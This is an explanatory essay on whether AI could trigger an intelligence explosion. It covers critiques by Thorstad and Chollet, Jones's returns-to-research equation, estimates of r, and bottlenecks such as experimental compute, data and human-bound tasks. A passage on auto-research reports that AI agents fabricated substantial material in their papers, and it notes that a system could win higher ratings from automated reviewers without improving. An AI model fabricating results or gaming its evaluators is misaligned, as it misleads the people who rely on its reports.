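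Whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds against any given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed the same problem in his own argument, and conceded that it would fail on some rescaled measures of intelligence. A better test, which does not depend on the scale, is whether each improvement lets the machines make the next one sooner. Progress in chess programs cannot be used for this test, because the programs do not design their successors.

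### Fishing in a deep pond

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence. He illustrates diminishing returns with a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish get harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

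One reply is that machines would be better researchers than people. Thorstad grants that they would find it easier to master a large body of knowledge, but he argues that the remaining ideas are hard for any researcher to find. He also expects bottlenecks, and notes that chip makers are already struggling with heat and with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His argument shows that research will get harder, but not that it will get harder faster than AI can supply more research. Moore's law is his best example of diminishing returns, but it also shows this gap. Maintaining the same rate of chip improvement took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Over that period, doubling every two years amounts to about a three-millionfold improvement. If research had grown even roughly as fast as chip power, it would easily have outpaced the growing difficulty. Better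 chips do not become chip designers, and a chip with twice the transistors is not twice as intelligent, so this is little evidence of how AI would fare. But it does show that a feedback loop can accelerate despite steeply diminishing returns.

Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the case for rapid growth. The best-known model comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In the version that Thorstad discusses, recalcitrance falls as the AI becomes more intelligent, so its intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom based this on the assumption that the capacity of computing systems had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that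 the effort had grown enormously, and that doubling a machine's hardware does not double its intelligence.

He also warns against extending a curve just because it has been steepening. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a 1960 model it became infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. Chalmers argued that even if growth in intelligence flattened out early, a modest gain in intelligence could matter a great deal if it came with a large gain in speed. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project had done in five years.

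### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning software, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that the idea rests on a mistake about intelligence. In his view, a mind is intelligent only in combination with a body, an environment, an upbringing and particular problems to solve, so improving the brain alone does no more good than speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

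Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answered that the real world is orderly, so most possible problems never come up. He gave the example of an eighteenth-century rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). Its estimates approach the true bias of any coin, and if the coin is fair, they are only slightly worse than a plain guess of 50%. A person is more general than the rule, and will also notice if heads and tails alternate. Yudkowsky concluded that generality is a matter of degree, and that people, who have walked on the Moon, have more of it than octopuses.

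Chollet also described the AI of 2017 as extremely specialised, which was fair at the time but is hard to say of AI today. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and others that translated a 500,000-line program into a different programming language in under two weeks.

His argument about civilisation is harder to dismiss. He wrote that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power, and that no individual could build a human-level AI because that takes the accumulated work of a whole civilisation. He saw no reason why an AI could do alone what no person can. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post in response, agreed that intelligence alone had rarely made anyone influential, but said that progress had become much faster.

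Yudkowsky repeated his point from 2007 that human minds are all much alike, and argued that machines need not share their limits. No human could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the best players, yet the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. He challenged Chollet to explain why building AI should be different. Szabo's point about simulation suggests an answer. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so a program can practise as fast as it can compute. But AI research involves experiments whose results nobody can calculate without running them, and these take time and hardware.

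Yudkowsky, who expects an explosion, allowed for this when he imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who still had to wait for their computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster rather than a thousand, which means 95% of the gain could be lost to the rest of the process. A fiftyfold speed-up would still be enough for an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

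Chollet's other main claim was that self-improving systems already surround us and do not explode. Science is the closest comparison, since discoveries provide tools for making further discoveries. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, had argued that science progresses at a roughly constant rate even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. He supported this with a toy model of a field containing 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and difficulty. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and choose the discoveries that will give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

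Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, and built this into a model of a self-improving AI, whose progress dwindled to nothing unless it received exponentially more computing power. His own numbers fall more slowly than that, because an exponential decline from 801 to 310 would have left the third researcher with about 120 points. In any case, a fixed supply of discoveries must eventually run out. Chollet acknowledged that the AI's progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, and an intelligence explosion may require only that initial period.

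Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had recently progressed linearly, but he blamed bureaucracy and noted that the world economy had grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. Neither example settles the matter, because Chollet relied largely on his impression of how much physicists had learned, and the economy grew with the help of more people and capital. AIs designing better AIs on a fixed stock of hardware would have to accelerate without that help.

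### Many machines and several routes

Chollet thought that civilisation, not any individual mind, was the system that improves itself, and he expected AI to contribute to it without changing its pace much. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also regard intelligence as social but expect a more dramatic change. They write that the explosion "is already here" in the debates inside AI reasoning models, in teams of people and machines, and in groups of AI agents that copy themselves and collaborate. They think the important question is whether people will build social institutions good enough for it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes societies of AI agents as just beginning to emerge, with weaker forms already in industrial use.

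Their view changes who takes part in an intelligence explosion more than it changes the conditions for one. Yudkowsky had deliberately used the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and he said it mattered little whether one agent or a hundred did the work, provided that they behaved coherently. The difference could matter a great deal to anyone trying to influence the outcome, because a society of agents may have no single set of goals to get right. But for an explosion to happen, a society of agents would still have to keep accelerating AI progress. The claim that the explosion is "already here" is premature if it means that years of progress now happen in months, and the existence of many cooperating agents isn't evidence that they do.

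Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they define roughly as a system more capable than a large organisation of humans. The other routes are scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, and recursive improvement, and all four could happen at once. For scaling, they estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these figures and rounding down gives a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or a ten-billion-fold increase if the trend continued for ten years. Chalmers's AI++ might therefore arrive through scaling alone, without machines designing machines, so its arrival would not prove that Good had been right about the explosion.

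They do not claim to know how much more capable AI would become as a result. If each equal gain in capability requires ten times as much effective compute, progress will be steady. If capability rises in proportion to compute, progress will be exponential, and recursive improvement could make it faster still. They agree with Thorstad that sustained faster-than-exponential growth is a strong assumption, and they expect frictions to bend the curve into an S well before it reaches infinity. But they say nobody knows at what point those frictions would start to slow growth, since AI has only just started to automate its own research.

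Chalmers's premises make it reasonable to believe that machines could take over the work of improving machines, and none of his critics has found a law of nature or a contradiction that forbids it. Whether the process then runs away depends on how much each improvement adds to the machines' research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Argument alone cannot determine these quantities, so researchers have to measure them.

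## When growth accelerates: the equation for returns to research

### The halving series

"Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, opens with a series that Solomonoff had published eleven years earlier. In it, machine speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, so that all the doublings fit into four years. A 2005 blog post, *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces the opening lines.

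When Yudkowsky stated the two-year doubling on a mailing list that November, Eugene Leitl answered that it was not true. He thought computers had already reached a "saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising. Two years later Robin Hanson quoted the series and challenged Yudkowsky to defend it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario. He saw no justification for continuing the doubling for ever, or for assuming that machines would have exactly the abilities of human engineers. He still thought it useful as a minimum case, because it included gains in speed but not in intelligence. He argued that once machines affect their own rate of progress, the record of human progress is no longer a guide to it.

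Chip designers have used computers for decades without starting the series. *Sustained Strong Recursion* helps explain why with a thought experiment. If Intel's engineers received much faster computers from the future in sealed boxes, their chips would probably not start doubling in speed every 1.8 months. The engineers would still think at human speed, so the series can begin only when machines take over the thinking.

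### From the series to an equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of economic growth in which new ideas become harder to find. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it. Chan and colleagues write its central equation as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, which in practice usually means its algorithmic efficiency, and *t* is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. *E* is the effective amount of research labour, with AI systems counted as the number of human researchers they could replace. The Greek letters λ (lambda) and β (beta) are fixed numbers that describe how research responds to extra labour and to past progress. They are easier to interpret after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate:

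growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.8, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder, and at β = 0 they do not get harder. If β and λ are both 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much research as the doubling before it. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above 0, growth slows down.

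Full automation changes this because *E* then depends on *A*. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. OpenAI's hardware could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level system costs no more to run than today's systems.

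Putting *A* in place of *E* gives:

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as *r* = λ/β. When *r* is above 1, the growing workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty, and growth speeds up as the software improves. When *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate, and when *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls. This is the same kind of threshold as the *k* of Yudkowsky's uranium pile, but it is defined by quantities that researchers can try to measure. Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point but otherwise has different values.

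In the 1996 series, λ = 1 and β = 0, so *r* is infinite. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*, so every doubling of *A* doubles the growth rate, and the next doubling takes half as long. The series has no diminishing returns of any kind, because no researcher duplicates another's work and no improvement is harder than the one before.

Real chip-making has diminishing returns, but they alone would not have stopped the doublings from speeding up. Between 1971 and 2014, chips went through about 21 doublings while the research behind them grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That makes *r* about 5. If λ is 1, each doubling would take 57% as long as the last, and the whole series would take 4.7 years instead of four. But this estimate counts all research spending, including equipment, and machines that supplied only the thinking would get a lower return.

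### Working through the numbers

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. They take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, because training efficiency has recently doubled about that often, and round the number of doublings up to nine:

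4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Starting from the same 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

4.5 × (1.15^9 − 1) / (1.15 − 1) ≈ 75 months

By then the growth rate has fallen to 29% of its initial level, but the software is 512 times as good as it was at the start, and it never stops improving.

The table compares these cases with three others. In all of them, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

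| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 50% | 9 months | 512 times the initial rate |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 40 months | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 115% | 75 months | 0.29 times |

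Two of the cases have the same *r* but run at quite different speeds, because *r* determines only whether progress accelerates. How sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If both of Chan and colleagues' parameters were half as large, progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. The software would also have to double in quality 17 times instead of 8.5, making it about 130,000 times as good instead of 360, and there may not be that much room for improvement.

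The estimate of λ = 1.40 is strangely high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord and other modellers assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. The estimate may be so high because some of the gains attributed to researchers came from something else that was growing at the same time. The 17-month figure therefore deserves less confidence than the claim that *r* is above 1.

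In another respect, the example is cautious, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when millions of machine researchers join a staff of thousands.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but *r* can be estimated from past growth. If efficiency has grown at a roughly constant rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues show that *r* then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort.

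Tadepalli (2026) gives a simple example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He estimates that AI's efficiency at a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. The number of research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives 1.07.

He also collects earlier estimates of *r*. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put it at 0.83 for computer chess in their 2024 survey of methods, *Estimating Idea Production*. In Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 and argued that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for the simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion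 be*.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill fitted Jones's model to three fields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They also gave 90% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 90% probability if the model and its assumptions are right.

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
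|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

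Ho and Whitfill's third field was reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only their interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Most of the central values are also above 1, but they are not independent, since several draw on the same fields and the same model. Together, they make acceleration after full automation quite plausible but are far from ruling out the opposite.

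### Why the estimates are weak

Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments. One problem is how to measure research effort. They counted the different authors who had published papers in each field. A narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Leaving people out doesn't bias the estimate of *r* if their numbers grew at the same rate as the rest. But if the neighbouring fields grew more slowly, the count exaggerates the growth in effort and the estimate is too low; if they grew faster, it is too high.

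Compute complicates the estimate more, because it grew at the same time as the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of the main stage of training has tripled each year, that staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold, and that the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If efficiency triples while researchers and their experimental compute both grow 2.5-fold, crediting the researchers with all of the progress gives an *r* of 1.2. If half of the credit belongs to compute, the figure for researchers alone is 0.6. Whether a software-driven explosion happens depends on the figure for researchers alone, because the hardware would no longer be growing.

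Some improvements also help only at large scale. Tadepalli cites research by Gundlach and colleagues that breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trace a factor of about 2,700 to changes whose benefits depend on how much compute the developer uses, leaving about 2.6 for everything else. *r* would be only about 0.1 if we counted just that remainder. Excluding all scale-dependent gains is too harsh a test, since a company with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover methods that work well at its own scale. But it shows how much of the historical record comes from a period of increasing scale.

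Another assumption is that the research workforce grows in proportion to software quality. This is reasonable for inference efficiency, which concerns the compute needed to run a finished system, because a company can run more copies when each one needs less compute. But most estimates of *r* use training efficiency, which concerns the compute needed to create a system of a given ability. Better training produces a better researcher, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues call the assumption potentially questionable. It could also be too pessimistic, because one brilliant researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones could.

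The estimates may also be too low because most leave out both improvements made after the main stage of training and better software for connecting a model to tools. Economists have tested Jones's equation on growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve far faster growth and a far larger workforce than any in those data, so even a precise historical estimate of *r* might be a poor guide.

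### Efficiency and capability

The condition that the return to research, *r*, must exceed 1 applies only under full automation. Before then, Cunningham and colleagues multiply *r* by the percentage rise in AI capabilities from a 1% rise in efficiency, and by the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capabilities. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product exceeds 1. If *r* is 1.4, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 1%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises research effort by only 0.5%, the product is 0.7 and progress does not sustain its own acceleration.

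Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the standard model treats research as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with a set of tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute.

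Efficiency and capability gains cannot substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the number of automated researchers does not grow. Each kind of progress therefore has its own *r*, and the smaller of the two determines the long-run outcome. If both are above 1, progress accelerates even though the human share of the tasks never quite reaches zero. This makes the speed of automation decisive, even if automation is never complete.

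For efficiency, Tadepalli arrives at the 1.07 given above. For capability, he uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. He combines the horizon's growth with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that people still do. After attributing a little under half of the horizon's growth to software, he estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

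Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varying inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

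The capability estimate is less reliable than its size suggests. It assumes that a system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that 96 METR tasks represent the mix of work in AI research. Ord also points out that time horizons resemble the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite at 100% reliability. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. It counts any gain beyond human ability at a task only as greater efficiency, so it would not capture an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about research.

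Measures of capability also depend on the choice of scale, as chess ratings do. Modellers prefer to measure efficiency partly because compute gives it a natural unit. But as Ord remarks, they are then modelling an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and have not yet modelled one of intelligence.

### The time between rounds of improvement

Jones's equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. As a result, if λ exceeds β even slightly, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord argues that this conclusion depends on the continuous form of the equation. Real improvements arrive in rounds, because someone has to design a change, train or modify a system, and put the result to work before it can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

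If the generation time has any lower limit, only finitely many rounds can take place before a given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite however large the gains become. Growth can still be fast. Suppose every round adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each round takes three months, these five rounds take fifteen months.

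For *A* to become infinite on some date, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds that each take half as long as the last meet this condition, but rounds of one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on do not. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and even adding the same fixed amount every round is enough.

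Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the rounds might keep getting shorter. Ord agrees that the rounds could shrink a good deal but expects each kind to reach a minimum length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines can take decades, while designing better training takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but such changes account for only a small part of a system's improvement and would soon run out.

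He therefore thinks it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than at first. Progress finally levels off as the software approaches some ceiling. The equation with a constant *r* above 1 could fit the second phase well and fail after that.

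This makes an explosion hard to recognise from early measurements. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, someone using the standard model would infer that it would reach infinity within a finite time. Ord shows that growth could continue in that pattern for ever without doing so. An estimate of *r* above 1 is still evidence for acceleration, but it covers only the range of progress in the data, and returns may differ beyond it. Near the threshold, small measurement errors lead to opposite forecasts. Ord suggests that companies might have to report their generation times as well.

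### How far the growth could go

An explosion's size depends on how much room for improvement is left when it begins. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first nine doublings make software about 500 times as efficient and take about 17 months, only a little more than twice as fast as the 40 months they would take at today's pace. The next nine would make it about 260,000 times as efficient and take about six weeks, instead of more than three years at today's pace. If software reaches its limit after the first nine doublings, most of the explosion never happens. The equation gives an infinite result about 19 months after the start, so it must stop being accurate before then.

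Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best possible program on the same hardware. Training data might lack the information needed for some skills, or progress might stall early because of weaknesses in the first system. Individual parts of the software also have ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If these are already 50% efficient, they can improve by at most a factor of two.

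In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and additional compute for the other half. They hold compute constant and let the AI workforce grow in proportion to software quality. Chan and colleagues' tenfold figure measures software alone. If compute has been contributing half of all progress and then stops growing, a tenfold speedup in software progress makes AI as a whole improve only five times as fast as before. A year's worth of progress would then take about ten weeks rather than five.

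An *r* below 1 would not rule out an explosion either, because *r* describes what happens after full automation and much of the acceleration could come earlier. If automation made the research workforce 100 times as large, λ were 0.5, and experiments could keep up, progress would immediately become ten times as fast. With an *r* of 0.8, it would then slow down, but the first eight doublings would still take only about five months, compared with three years at today's pace. Ord similarly points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

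## What could slow or stop the loop

In Jones's equation, progress depends only on the amount of research labour and on how advanced the software already is. A real AI company also needs chips for experiments, data to train on and time for training runs to finish, and it may need people for some tasks long after machines do the rest. Any of these could delay, slow or limit an intelligence explosion even as the number of machine researchers grew, and some could stop it altogether.

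### Compute for experiments

In a software-driven explosion, a growing number of machine researchers would share the same chips, so each would have fewer to experiment with. How much this slows progress depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements.

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Researchers with few chips, for example, might compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale. Inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. A haulage firm with ten lorries gains almost nothing by hiring a hundredth driver.

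Economists often combine the two inputs in this formula:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for research, *L* is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1. The table shows the effect of extra labour when compute is fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

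| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 times | unlimited |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the equation for software progress. If σ is above 1, the old condition that *r* must exceed 1 still holds. If σ is exactly 1, *r* times labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed group of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

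They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of compute from chip rental rates. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

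The baseline model assumes that researchers need computing power. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research costs. Companies behave this way when they can replace labour with compute, and the model gives a σ of 2.58.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If labour could easily have replaced the experiments, they would have hired more people instead. The model estimates σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless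 without extra experiments.

The two models therefore explain the same purchases differently. In the first, companies bought more compute because it was a bargain, while in the second, they kept spending more on it because they could not do without it. It is hard to tell from the data which is right. The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute especially weakens the second model, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The baseline result is also fragile, since σ fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold of 1, and too close to 1 to be distinguished from it with this data.

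More efficient algorithms would not relieve the shortage in the second model, because they would make experiments and full-scale training more efficient by the same proportion, leaving the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. Better extrapolation could help. If a trial at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one at full scale. But researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, since a fixed ability does not change whether progress accelerates. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the regular relationship between a model's size and its performance extends to very small models, but only if researchers tune them fully. It concludes that small trials can already guide research on model design but are much less useful for research on training data.

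Machine researchers could also think more before each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 made better use of compute at higher reasoning settings. At the highest setting, it often wrote numerical predictions before an experiment and listed conditions for stopping it early. This is direct evidence that reasoning can replace some experimental compute, although reasoning also uses compute and the result comes from test tasks.

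AI agents may currently be too poor at designing experiments to benefit from more compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a small trial in which a coding agent repeated eight research projects on much more powerful chips. Its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. But a shortage of chips may start to matter once agents have enough good ideas to test.

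Experimental compute is the bottleneck that could most plausibly prevent a software-driven explosion. But because compute and labour are complements, a fixed supply of compute only limits progress to some multiple of its present speed, and nobody knows that multiple. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, unlimited labour doubles research effort when compute has a weight of 0.5, but increases it tenfold when compute has a weight of 0.1.

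### Data and feedback

AI models also need training data, and so far they have relied heavily on internet data and examples of expert work. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Companies have partly replaced this material with practice. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the model learns from the successful ones. This works well for mathematics and programming, because a computer can quickly check a formal proof or test code. It works less well for biology, where testing a treatment can require laboratory experiments and patients.

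Much of AI research is easy to check. An agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version learns faster. Judging whether a whole study is sound is harder. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that two automated reviewers rated papers written by AI agents more highly than human reviewers did, and that the agents still fabricated a substantial amount. A system that learned from such reviewers might get higher ratings from them without getting better at research.

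Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, such as improving a score on an AI research benchmark, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag. They also consider that AI might become very good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, which would slow the loop itself. But they cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has let models get more out of the same data. A data shortage seems more likely to make an explosion uneven, and to delay its effects in fields with slow feedback, than to prevent it.

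### Tasks that stay with people

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that the last tenth of the work has to stay at human speed. If machines do the other nine tenths ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If they do it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can never go more than ten times as fast as before. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

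maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *S* is how many times faster that share gets done. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy admits the formula is simplistic, partly because it treats the remaining human share as fixed.

If a tenth of the work could not be sped up, the overall pace could increase at most tenfold, which would still be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. If half of the work stayed with people, the pace could at most double.

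Economists have applied similar reasoning to whole economies. Charles Jones, whose 1995 model underlies the equation for research, calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". His example is software, which makes up about 2% of American output. Even an infinite amount of it would make people only about 2% richer, because everything else would still be scarce. Jones also notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, however quickly a computer can invert it.

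Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look for the effect in American economic history. They estimate that the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. The gains from automation therefore come gradually, as tasks move from people to machines, which improve faster. The two economists attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a Princeton discussion with them. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

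Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are much less dramatic than those of many AI researchers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites their forecasts that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, as reported in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) by the blogger Bayesian Investor, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040. He expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than the economists assume. Someone can accept that weak links exist and still disagree with Jones and Tonetti about how long those links will last.

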